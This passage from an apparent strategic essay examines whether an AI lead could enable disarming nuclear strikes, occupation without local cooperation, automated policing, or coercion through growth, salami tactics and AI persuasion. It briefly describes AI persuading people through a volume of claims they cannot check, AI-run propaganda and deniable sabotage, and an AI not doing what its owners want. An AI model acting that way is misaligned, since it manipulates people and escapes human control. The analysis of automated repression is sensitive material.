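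A more realistic aim is to strike before the rival's leaders can order a response. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the situation and order a response. A cyberattack could widen that gap. The defender can close it by letting lower commanders order a launch or by building an automatic launch system. Neither has to be expensive, but Goldstein and Salib call such strategies extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

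### Missile defence

An attacker is unlikely to destroy every weapon on the ground, so it also needs missile defence, which Pimpale says makes a disarming strike viable. Missiles from Russia or China take less than half an hour to reach the United States, and they can release cheap decoys along with their warheads. By his figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If 30 warheads survived an American attack and the United States fired all 44 interceptors at them, about 10 would still get through, even if it could tell all the warheads from the decoys.

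AI could help an interceptor distinguish warheads from decoys, predict their paths and react sooner. It might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. But a system has to learn from examples to recognize decoys, and rivals have good reason to hide their decoys or stage misleading tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a defence that would cost around $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

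Interceptors in space could hit a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases any decoys. But satellites keep moving, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a figure of more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Pimpale proposes a constellation of about 100,000. At 1,600 per missile, that constellation would stop about 60 missiles launched together from the same area, and fewer if their engines burned out sooner than the Hwasong-18's. It could probably stop the few missiles that survived a successful first strike, but not an arsenal that the first strike had missed.

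Pimpale's case depends mainly on cost. In his example, an attacker's missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI brought the interceptor down to $100,000 while the missile stayed at $1 million, the defence would win. That would require a hundredfold reduction, but he predicts that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s. This would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the attacker could then add decoys.

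Pimpale's evidence for the savings comes from two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. The rest goes on making and launching the rockets, including materials and manual labour. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall by a half to two-thirds. Pimpale argues that the saving could be closer to tenfold, because the price of bought components also includes a lot of engineering and testing, and military suppliers have more paperwork to automate. But research costs matter most when a factory makes only a few units, and a factory making 100,000 interceptors would already spread them very thinly.

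Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reportedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal city, and a state could smuggle a bomb into enemy territory in advance. Goldstein and Salib mention that a weak, desperate state could also threaten to ruin the global climate by blowing up a hidden stockpile on its own soil. Missile defence could not prevent this, though most governments would struggle to make the threat credible.

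### Can a technological lead outrun the defender?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument rests mainly on the defender's ability to respond. Nuclear states have been adapting to each other's inventions for eighty years, and many of the adaptations are simple. A country doesn't need the best AI to build decoys or drive its missile trucks faster. It only has to leave the attacker with enough doubt that a strike would succeed, while the attacker has to overcome every part of the arsenal at once. Winter-Levy admits that the defense could fail if AI gave one side an advantage faster than the other could respond. Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could significantly change their assessment.

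*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case from the 1950s. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, the United States would have been strongly tempted to attack. In reality, missiles improved slowly enough that the Soviet Union had time to protect its forces. Pimpale thinks AI could deprive a defender of that time. He estimates that a state could become able to disarm a rival 2 to 5 years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, because it could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next.

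Mazarr's point that testing and production can take years applies here too. Pimpale acknowledges that however capable the AI is, research can eventually go no faster than people can run experiments. Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology, particularly for an operation in which one mistake could kill millions of people. For comparison, the Trump administration estimated that building Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, would take three years, which the same blog post describes as generous.

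A rival would also see some of the preparations. As Winter-Levy points out, a state could quietly use AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects, but it couldn't hide an ocean full of sensors or a huge missile defence. This complicates Pimpale's plan, because the shield he considers essential would also give the rival the most warning. He suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space. Spies could expose the disguise, and the more satellites the attacker needs, the harder they would be to explain. The rival could use the warning to build more missiles and submarines, disperse its launchers, or try to sabotage the leading state's AI.

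The time only helps a country that can use it. According to the blog post, the United States probably couldn't disarm China even after winning the race to human-level AI, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has a far larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its advantage in numbers might gradually lose its value. Smaller nuclear powers are the easiest to disarm because they have fewer weapons and fewer ways to hide them, but some have powerful allies. If China wanted to attack the United States, it would also have to consider British and French submarines, because the NATO treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Pimpale thinks it's unclear whether Britain or France would retaliate, but an attacker that wanted to be sure would have to disarm them in the same few minutes as the United States.

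## Would automation make a conquered population's cooperation unnecessary?

A state that had disarmed its nuclear rival could occupy the rival's country without fearing for its own cities. It would then have mines, farms and power stations to run. Conquerors have nearly always got the conquered to do this work, by threats, rewards or both. How much machines could change this depends on how much past conquerors needed the people they ruled.

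### How conquest has paid

Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) tested whether nationalist resistance makes occupying a modern society cost more than it earns, using the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders could exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a critical review in Times Higher Education, gives his overall estimate that, in economic terms, a surly vassal is worth about half as much as a committed ally. For example, if a conqueror puts 40 per cent of its own output into a war and extracts 20 per cent of an occupied country's, the occupied economy adds half as much to the war effort as a home economy of the same size.

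France under German occupation shows how much a conqueror can extract. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White's *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* describes French payments to Germany as one of the largest recorded international transfers. It estimates that the burden was equivalent to cutting French consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years, not counting the workers drafted to Germany. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, Germany's reparations to the Allies between 1923 and 1931 came to 83 per cent of one year's output, and the collaborationist Vichy government paid far more in about half the time. Germany had to frighten or persuade one government, which then did most of the remaining work, with French officials raising the money and French police keeping order.

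Liberman thinks economic development makes a country easier to exploit, because it gives the occupier more ways to put pressure on people. Per person, West Europeans contributed much more to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did. But an occupier has to be willing to use the pressure. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, to collect overdue reparations. German miners and railwaymen refused to work for the occupiers, and the German government paid them while they resisted. The occupiers tried to manage without their cooperation and brought in their own railway staff. Because they couldn't replace most of the miners, coal deliveries recovered only after Germany called off the resistance that autumn.

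The historian Ronald Robinson argued in a 1972 essay that European governments were seldom willing to pay for enough soldiers and officials to rule their overseas colonies directly. So they struck bargains with local chiefs, landowners, merchants and clerks, who kept order and collected taxes in return for protection or profit. In British India, roughly a thousand senior civil servants, most of them British, administered some 300 million people. On Robinson's theory, colonial rule ended when the rulers ran out of collaborators, because they then had to leave or fight a war they couldn't afford. In *Blood and robots* (2019), an article on the politics of automated warfare, Gartzke similarly thinks that the labour cost of occupation helped end European colonialism, and that powerful states found it cheaper to rely on local dictators.

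Alex Danchev, who reviewed the book in Times Higher Education, objects that Liberman's account of the profits of conquest leaves out the largest loss, which comes from how other countries react. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, and Japan's expansion led to a war with the United States that destroyed its empire. This is a good reason to doubt that conquest left the conquerors better off in the end. The objection would matter less to a state whose lead in AI was so large that no coalition could stop it.

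### The Spanish precedent

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors, who had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. But native allies made up perhaps 98 per cent of Hernán Cortés's army in the war against the Aztecs. When his lieutenant Pedro de Alvarado invaded Guatemala in 1524, he brought thousands of soldiers from central Mexico and exploited a rivalry between two Maya peoples. In 1536 an Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco, and would probably have destroyed them if several thousand Andeans, including two of the Inca ruler's brothers, had not sided with the Spaniards. In Yucatán the Spaniards found only small and unreliable allies, and they never controlled the whole peninsula.

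The Spaniards also depended on local institutions for their profits. At first few of them could speak the local languages, so they left many native rulers in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In some areas they replaced the Aztecs, who had imposed these systems only a few generations earlier.

Technology still mattered a great deal. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of Cortés's soldiers, had fought the Aztecs for decades without overthrowing them. Spanish weapons let a small force survive battles it would otherwise have lost, and this attracted allies. Ships let the Spaniards bring reinforcements across an ocean that no Aztec army could cross.

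Each conquest also supplied soldiers and food for the next. Suppose it takes 1,000 soldiers to hold a province. If the province supplies 1,200, the army available for further conquest grows by 200 each time and the conqueror can keep going. If it supplies 800, that army shrinks by 200 each time and expansion eventually stops. A fairly small advantage can therefore bring enormous gains if it pushes a conqueror past the point where each province supplies more soldiers than it takes to hold. An AI-led state might pass that point without allies if the factories it captured could build the robots that held the next province. The Spanish conquests are good evidence that a military advantage can grow with each victory, but they give little reason to think that a conqueror can manage without cooperation.

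### Why rich states stopped conquering

Many countries now have easily extractable wealth and weak armies, yet powerful states rarely try to conquer them. In *Crude Calculations* (2021), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz explain this by productivity. Higher productivity lets a state conquer with fewer soldiers and less equipment, but it also makes each soldier and machine more valuable at home, so the state gives up more by sending them to war. The net effect depends on the type of innovation, since military innovation mainly reduces the labour and capital a conquest requires, while civilian innovation mainly raises what they could earn in peacetime.

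The table illustrates this with made-up numbers for a conquest that needs 50 units of labour and capital at the start. The last row adds the value of the prize, which AI might change.

| | Units needed | Peacetime earnings per unit | Cost of conquest | Value of the prize | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Civilian productivity rises fivefold | 50 | 5 | 250 | 100 | −150 |
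| Civilian and military productivity both rise fivefold | 10 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Both rise fivefold and the prize triples in value | 10 | 5 | 50 | 300 | 250 |

Coe and Markowitz document that investment in innovation has gone mostly to civilian uses since at least 1950, which resembles the second row. They then use the costs of comparable wars to estimate upper and lower bounds on what the United States and Iraq, which differ widely in productivity, could each gain by conquering a very tempting target, the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf. Both effects appear in the estimates, but the loss of peacetime earnings is larger and is enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's high-productivity states.

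The test covers two possible conquerors and one region, and its estimates come from wars fought by human soldiers, so it can't be applied directly to an army of machines. AI would affect every column of the table. Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of soldiers a conquest needs. As long as chips and robots were scarce, war would be more expensive because the same equipment could earn a great deal in a booming civilian economy. If factories could build almost any number of robots, diverting some to an invasion would cost little more than building replacements. Civilian innovation would also have more military uses, since software that runs a warehouse may help run a supply depot near the front. A state could then get much of its military improvement from civilian spending, as in the third row.

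### When machines do the work

*AGI & War*, a short forum post, argues that the biggest change would be in how much a conquered country is worth. The economist Garett Jones had suggested that superintelligence need not lead to disaster, since strong countries today mostly trade with weak ones and don't destroy them. The post replies that strong countries do this because people produce most of a country's value and are very hard to steal. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, but Mexico would not be worth conquering without willing Mexican workers, and the United States would lose a trading partner. AGI, an AI that could do any human job, would push wages down to the cost of running it. People would then live mainly off their property, which an invader can take. The United States could seize Mexico's natural resources and put copies of its own AI to work there, even if it had killed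 the whole population.

Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of land, buildings and machines. An invader that nobody will work for doesn't get even the 40, because land and machines produce very little on their own. An invader with a machine workforce could get the whole 100, minus the cost of running the machines. With automation, the conqueror would therefore no longer need the population, and everything else in the country would become more useful to the conqueror. The population would also lose much of its bargaining power.

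*Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) provides some support for the idea that a state's sources of income affect its motive for conquest. It attributes the historical decline of conquest to the rise of states that live from production, and finds that states living from land rents still have strong economic reasons to seize territory. If machines made labour cheap while land and energy stayed scarce, more states might come to resemble those that live from land rents. But a rich AI economy might also live mainly from what its machines produce, and it isn't obvious that its government would then behave like the government of a rent-dependent state.

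Gartzke expects automation to weaken one old motive for atrocities. Victors have sometimes killed or expelled a defeated population so that it couldn't raise another army, and this would achieve little once military strength came from factories. He may be right about that. But a conqueror that wants land and has its own workers wouldn't need the inhabitants, and it would have another reason to remove them, since they would occupy the land and might resist.

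### Robots, wreckage and trade

No state in 2026 has nearly the number or quality of robots this would take. AI has advanced fastest at work done on a computer, such as programming and mathematics. Gartzke pointed out in 2019 that robots had mostly taken over repetitive but precise tasks, while people still did much unskilled work more cheaply. An occupier with superhuman software and few robots could probably replace a finance ministry before it could replace a mine's workforce. It would need cooperation from manual workers more than from the kind of officials Germany relied on in France. Better software might help engineers design robots quickly, but somebody would still have to build millions of them.

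Much property is also easy to destroy. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, and crews took months to put them out. Most of the oil stayed in the ground, so Kuwait kept most of its wealth. An advanced factory is much more fragile than an oil field, since a few explosives or deliberate mistakes might ruin equipment that takes years to replace. *AGI & War* counts both natural resources and factories as "property", but land, ore, oil and sunlight are safer prizes than things a defeated army could destroy as it retreats.

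Trade may also remain cheaper than conquest. A state that can afford a robot army can probably afford to buy ore, and the seller will deliver it without being guarded. According to the post, the sea floor will become prime real estate because of its minerals, cooling water and geothermal energy. A leading state could develop parts of it, or its own deserts, without invading anyone. Conquest becomes more attractive if the owner refuses to sell, or if resources become so scarce that buying them for decades would cost more than one war.

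Even if machines did all the work, people living nearby could still sabotage them. Iraqi insurgents attacked the country's pipelines hundreds of times after the 2003 invasion. An occupier can replace striking workers, but it still needs people to leave its equipment alone. It has to deter saboteurs, physically keep them away, or drive out everyone who might become one, and automation would let it expel people without losing its workforce.

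### Policing by machine

Suppressing a population takes a lot of people, and Gartzke remarks that heavy bombers and submarines are poor at crowd control. American counterinsurgency doctrine has used a rule of thumb of about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq's roughly 25 million people in 2003, that would have meant 500,000, about three times the number of foreign troops there. Gartzke thinks cheap ground robots could patrol and do the other routine work of occupation for much less than reliable human occupiers, and that states might even run an occupation remotely. He cites Israel's use of remote-controlled systems to patrol its borders as an early example. If each robot cost $50,000, which is only a guess, 500,000 would cost $25 billion, well below the annual cost of the Iraq war at its height.

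Occupiers have also needed local police and officials because they know the language and the neighbourhood, and can often tell who planted a bomb. An AI that translates speech, recognizes faces and searches phone records could do much of this. The local collaborators Robinson describes might therefore become dispensable before ordinary workers. An occupier that could watch every village itself wouldn't need a chief to keep order. The population could then no longer end foreign rule just by persuading its clerks and policemen to resign.

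A conqueror with automated police would still need the inhabitants to obey. When a robot patrol enforces a curfew, most people stay indoors to avoid arrest, which is coercion, like the police officer's come-along hold. Policing becomes brute force only when it physically confines people, and few states would want to lock up a whole country. Automated policing would mostly make coercion cheaper and more precise.

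Automation would help enforce some kinds of obedience more than others. A camera can show whether somebody has left the house, but not whether an engineer has tried hard to solve a problem. An AI that understood engineering could check the work and punish people who held back, so it might become easier to force experts to use their skills. But by then the occupier could probably use the same AI to do most of the engineering.

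### Soldiers who could refuse

A conqueror also depends on its own army and government. According to Times Higher Education, Liberman thought occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis if the German army had remained loyal and brutal and the Allies had not intervened. The end of Soviet control in eastern Europe shows that a strong army can't hold an empire if the government won't use it. In 1989 Soviet troops could have put down the protests, as they had put down earlier ones, but Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send them.

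Refusal by people lower down can be just as decisive. When crowds filled Petrograd in February 1917, much of the garrison joined them and the tsar's government fell within days. In Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920, mutinous soldiers easily seized Berlin. Workers then went on strike, many civil servants ignored the new government's orders, and the central bank refused to give it money. The putsch's leaders could not govern without this cooperation, and the putsch collapsed in less than a week.

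Autonomous weapons would remove some of these choices. A machine that fires on command doesn't desert, sympathize with a crowd or worry about prosecution after the war. AI could also do the work of officials who might resign or leak documents. This might make a ruler's own soldiers dispensable well before the conquered population, because an army has to do fewer kinds of work than a whole economy. Gartzke extends the argument to domestic politics. He thinks democracy exists partly because large populations are harder to coerce than to govern by consent. If machines can easily repress foreigners, they can also repress a country's own citizens, and a government that needs few soldiers has less reason to keep ordinary people loyal. He calls part of this argument highly speculative.

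Even with automation, a ruler would need some subordinates to maintain the machines, update their software and control who can command them. A government that relies on a few hundred technicians is safer from mass desertion than one that relies on 200,000 soldiers, but a single technician may be able to disable more of the army than any soldier could. The ruler could also lose control of the machines if an enemy took over the software or the AI did not do what its owners wanted.

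### More wars that settle less

Gartzke predicts that robotic war will become more frequent and less decisive. Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own people will die in them. If they can send machines instead, they will fight more often, over smaller issues and with less debate at home. They may use drones and similar weapons almost continuously to wear down a rival without ever fighting a large war.

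Losing robots instead of soldiers also makes the fighting less informative. In the theory of war Gartzke uses, governments often fight because they disagree about who would win and how much each side is willing to suffer. Fighting with heavy losses can settle both questions. But a state that fights on after losing robots reveals much less about its willingness to suffer than one that fights on after losing soldiers. The side whose robots are beaten may therefore conclude that its opponent would give up after a few human casualties. It can refuse to surrender, build more robots and try again. Gartzke expects the winner to respond by seizing or destroying its opponent's factories, and both sides to attack civilians more, because there will be few soldiers to attack.

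The war in Ukraine fits only part of this. By 2025 both sides were using millions of drones and the front was moving slowly, but soldiers were still on the battlefield and dying in very large numbers. We therefore can't tell from this war whether one fought almost entirely by machines would be harder to end.

Gartzke's prediction of long, indecisive wars is also hard to reconcile with his expectation that robots will revive occupation. A robot war settles little if the loser keeps its territory and can rebuild. But if the winner's ground robots can occupy the factories and police the towns, the loser can't easily build another army, even if it refuses to sign anything. Machines that can only bomb and raid would probably produce the wars he describes, but ones that can also hold ground might make some wars much more decisive, particularly when the winner wants land or minerals and needs nothing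 from the people who live there.

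## Could an AI leader get its way without provoking retaliation?

A state that can't reliably disarm a nuclear rival may still be able to get what it wants without provoking nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons protect only what a government would fight a nuclear war to keep, and most disputes between states are about less than that. A leading state could grow so rich that the rival's refusals no longer mattered, take what it wanted in small steps, or persuade the rival's leaders to give it up.

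### Growing faster than a rival

A company that builds a second factory today has to find workers for it, and the supply of workers grows slowly. If robots could do the work, factories could build robots to staff the next factories, and output would compound. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks.

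Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how long a fully automated economy would take to duplicate all its machinery. With 2017 production methods and nearly all output reinvested, it would take about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses similar data, gives a doubling time of 1.2 years after allowing for construction delays and costlier minerals and energy, or about 2.2 years if people also consume part of the output. But the first doubling would take several years, because today's economy has few robots or machines for making them.

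Most economists expect much less growth than this. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and an estimate of 2.8 points by three academic economists. RAND simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that AI agents could add 3.8 points. Much of the disagreement is about whether machines will be able to do all physical work. Binder calculates what would follow if they could, but this is little evidence of how likely that is or how soon it might happen.

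Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year. The leader's output doubles every two years, and the rival's grows by 3 per cent a year. After ten years the leader produces 3,200 and the rival 134. If the leader spends 4 per cent of its output on its armed forces, that is 128, almost the rival's entire output. If the leader instead grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the rival, which is RAND's figure, its economy would be only about 44 per cent larger after ten years, which might not change the military balance much.

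The rival might also automate, but later. If it follows the same path two years behind, the leader's economy will be twice the size of the rival's if both double every two years, or four times the size if both double every year.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which larger economies also grow faster. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then leave everyone else behind if it kept its technology from spreading. Preventing that spread would be difficult even for a government that tried hard. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. If an American AI taught German workers to build advanced robots, the robots and the factories that made them would be in Germany.

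### What a larger economy can take

A much larger economy could take many things that its rival doesn't own without needing the rival's help, though the rival might object. The leader could mine the sea floor, offer the rival's allies and customers better terms, and put satellites and factories in space. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that claimed most of the solar system could make a temporary lead permanent.

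The rival's own territory is different because a larger economy would not by itself remove the rival's ability to retaliate. A missile keeps its range when the country that built it becomes relatively poor, and a hundred warheads would destroy as many cities in an economy of 3,200 as in an economy of 100. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's output could amount to thirty years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. But by most estimates the American economy was at least about twice the size of the Soviet one throughout the Cold War, and the Soviet Union still built missiles and submarines that the United States could not safely attack. AI might turn extra output into better weapons much faster, but the leader would then need a disarming attack or a missile shield to succeed, with the difficulties those involve.

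A rich state can also withhold what others need. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that landlords rarely evict tenants by force. Cutting off the water and electricity is slower but less likely to start a fight. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in Italy against American wishes, and their government warned that it would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew, which it soon did. Withholding supplies was still coercion, because the French had to decide to leave.

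Such pressure has worked less well against nuclear weapons themselves. China supplies much of North Korea's food and fuel and has an economy hundreds of times larger. Yet North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 over Chinese objections and has built dozens since. China has probably never used all its economic power over North Korea, partly because it fears what would happen if North Korea collapsed. A leading state would have the same worry about any nuclear rival it tried to coerce through economic pressure.

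### The Soviet precedent

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Soviet collapse as a precedent for disempowering a nuclear state without defeating it. The United States could afford a long arms race better than the Soviet Union could, and the strain contributed to the Soviet Union's political collapse. The essay suggests that Russia might eventually collapse in the same way.

The precedent does show that a nuclear arsenal can't save a state from every danger. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991, but they were useless against its failing economy and the republics that wanted to leave.

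The Soviet collapse is weaker as evidence that a richer rival can cause a collapse. The Soviet Union had spent very heavily on its military for decades. Its growth had been slowing since the 1970s, oil prices fell sharply in 1986, and Gorbachev's reforms loosened Moscow's control over both the economy and the republics. Historians disagree about how much the arms race contributed to the collapse. Much also depended on decisions by Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev's refusal to use troops to keep control of eastern Europe.

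The United States did not direct the outcome either. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", and their parliament declared independence a few weeks later. The United States had waited more than forty years for its rival to fail, and Russia kept most of the Soviet nuclear weapons. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia's economy was less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, but the risk of nuclear war still helped keep NATO troops out of the fighting.

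AI might compress those forty years into ten. That would make the precedent a worse fit, because a government that saw itself falling behind so quickly would have more reason to fight while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China had its bomb by 1964, but a state that feared for its survival might be more willing to attack.

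### Small gains and an unclear threshold

The leading state might prefer to take part of what it wants now. If each loss is too small to justify a nuclear war, the rival may accept them all, although it would have fought to prevent the total loss. Strategists call this "salami tactics", after a boast by the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi that he had cut off his opponents like slices of salami. Schelling says a child must have invented the method. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, stands up, starts wading, and is soon swimming out of sight.

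According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), which models the method with game theory, it is most attractive when five conditions hold:

- Retaliation would cost the rival a lot.
- The rival probably couldn't reverse the gain.
- The gain is cheap to make.
- The rival doesn't much fear further losses.
- The state making the gain expects more opportunities to follow.

A large lead in AI would probably help with four of these. Cheap drones could occupy a reef or close a stretch of airspace overnight, and strong conventional forces could do great damage to a rival that tried to reverse the move. But the lead would make it harder to calm the rival's fear of further losses. The stronger the leading state grows, the less believable it will be when it says it wants nothing more.

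*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies the method to Taiwan. The United States could build up overwhelming conventional forces step by step and then press for Taiwan's independence. It could also use AI to carry out many small, plausibly deniable attacks on Chinese industry and research. China would fall further behind without suffering an attack that clearly called for a nuclear response.

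It is difficult to stay below the nuclear threshold because nobody can say where it is. Schelling points out that governments can't define most commitments in detail, and no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Governments may also prefer to leave the threshold vague, since an opponent who doesn't know where it is has to be more careful. Even the rival's leaders may not know what they would do, because the decision could depend on their hold on power, domestic politics or personal pride at that moment.

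Recent experience suggests that the threshold for nuclear use can be higher than official statements imply. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and destroyed several Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Russia responded with conventional weapons, although its published doctrine mentions attacks that undermine its nuclear forces as a possible reason for nuclear use. But a much stronger state can't infer from these cases how Russia would respond to it, because Ukraine could not have gone on to conquer Russia.

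A run of successes doesn't prove that the next step is safe. If each small gain carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, a state would have about an 82 per cent chance of making ten gains without a war, and its leaders might conclude that the rival was bluffing. Over twenty gains, the chance of war would be about a third. In reality the risk would probably rise with each gain, because the rival would have less left to give up and more evidence of what its opponent intends. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union made this kind of mistake in Cuba, where it increased its military presence for a long time without a strong American response, until the missiles of 1962 provoked one. AI could help a leading state model the rival's leaders, but it would have almost no examples of nuclear retaliation to learn from.

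### Talking a rival out of retaliation

A leading state might also use AI to convince the rival's leaders that a dispute isn't worth fighting over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) tested AI models against skilled human persuaders. In three of the four experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the policy discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes.

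| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching sessions they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

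AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message and began replying in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

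These results don't show that AI could talk a president out of retaliating. The donors risked at most a pound, and the other participants were giving opinions on policies they had no power to change. A president would know that the argument came from an enemy and would have advisers to attack it. A campaign can succeed by shifting an average, but a state that has just seized something from a nuclear power needs a few particular people to hold back. Even AI won over only 48 per cent of the participants who started out opposed.

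The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could not detect any effect on a new donation. Persuasion that fades within months may still last long enough to get someone through a crisis, but a government that gives up territory can regret it for decades. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but nobody has tested this.

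*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on an unaided person but less well on leaders with their own AI advisers, because the leaders would trust those advisers more and the advisers would be arguing for the truth. The experiments give some reason to doubt that truth helps much when people judge for themselves, though an AI adviser could check claims that its user couldn't. A country that bought its advisers from the leading state would have less protection. The more realistic danger may be a campaign aimed at many officials over several years. The essay imagines propaganda of this kind convincing the Chinese elite that a war over Taiwan was unwinnable. If the war really were unwinnable, though, the propaganda would mainly be conveying a threat of denial.

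Persuasion fits neither of Schelling's categories, because it obtains compliance without a threat. It can change how much the target values what is in dispute, which Pape thought an attacker could rarely do. In the earlier example of his formula, a government resisted because a 60 per cent chance of keeping a province worth 100 outweighed expected damage worth 40. If an AI convinced the government that the province was worth only 60, resistance would be worth 36 − 40 = −4, and the government would give in. Without the expected damage, resistance would still be worth 36, and the government would keep resisting. Persuasion therefore achieves more when the target already expects damage, and a state would probably combine persuasion with threats.

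### What each route still needs from the rival

Economic growth can make the rival's compliance unnecessary when the rival doesn't control what the leader wants, or when the leader can produce a substitute. A state with its own mines in space doesn't need a treaty about the rival's mines. But if it wants the rival's land, or an end to the rival's weapons programme, a larger economy only helps it make better threats and offers.

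The leading state can get compliance more easily through small gains, because the rival gives up only a little each time, but the rival must still choose not to retaliate after each one. The exception would be a series of gains that amounted to a slow disarming attack. If years of deniable sabotage ruined the rival's submarines and launch networks, the leading state would eventually no longer depend on the rival's restraint.

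Persuasion works only through the rival's choice, however skilfully an AI shapes it. A president who has agreed to give something up can change their mind, or lose office to someone who was never persuaded, and the country will still have missiles to retaliate with.

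## Do threats of pain still work when machines fight and decide?

Threats, like small gains and persuasion, depend on a person on the other side who decides not to fight. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that a tank or a bulldozer can force its way through traffic whatever anyone else wants. An ordinary driver can only threaten a collision and hope that the other driver sees him and values his own car or limbs enough to give way. Schelling adds that this threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

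In 1966 an unmanned vehicle was one that nobody was steering, but modern ones react to what is in front of them. In his 2019 essay *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne describes Jaguar Land Rover's concept for a self-driving car with cartoon-like eyes that turn towards a pedestrian who is about to step out. The car should stop for anyone in its path. If pedestrians could rely on that, they would walk out whenever they liked, so Payne thinks the eyes are there to make them less sure that it will stop. The car can't be injured, yet it gives way more readily than many human drivers because its makers don't want it to kill anyone.

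Schelling mentions that Gandhi could stop trains by getting his followers to lie down on the tracks. A driverless train would stop only if the railway company had fitted it with sensors and programmed it to stop. Automation moves the decision from the driver to somebody at the company. A threat against a machine therefore has to matter to whoever decides what the machine will do.

### Robots at the front

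An attacker has to destroy a robot, jam it or get past it, because a robot can't be frightened into leaving its post. A battle between robots is therefore closer to pure brute force than any battle between people. But the leaders who sent the robots still live in a capital city with millions of other people, and a missile aimed at that city threatens all of them whether soldiers or machines guard the border.

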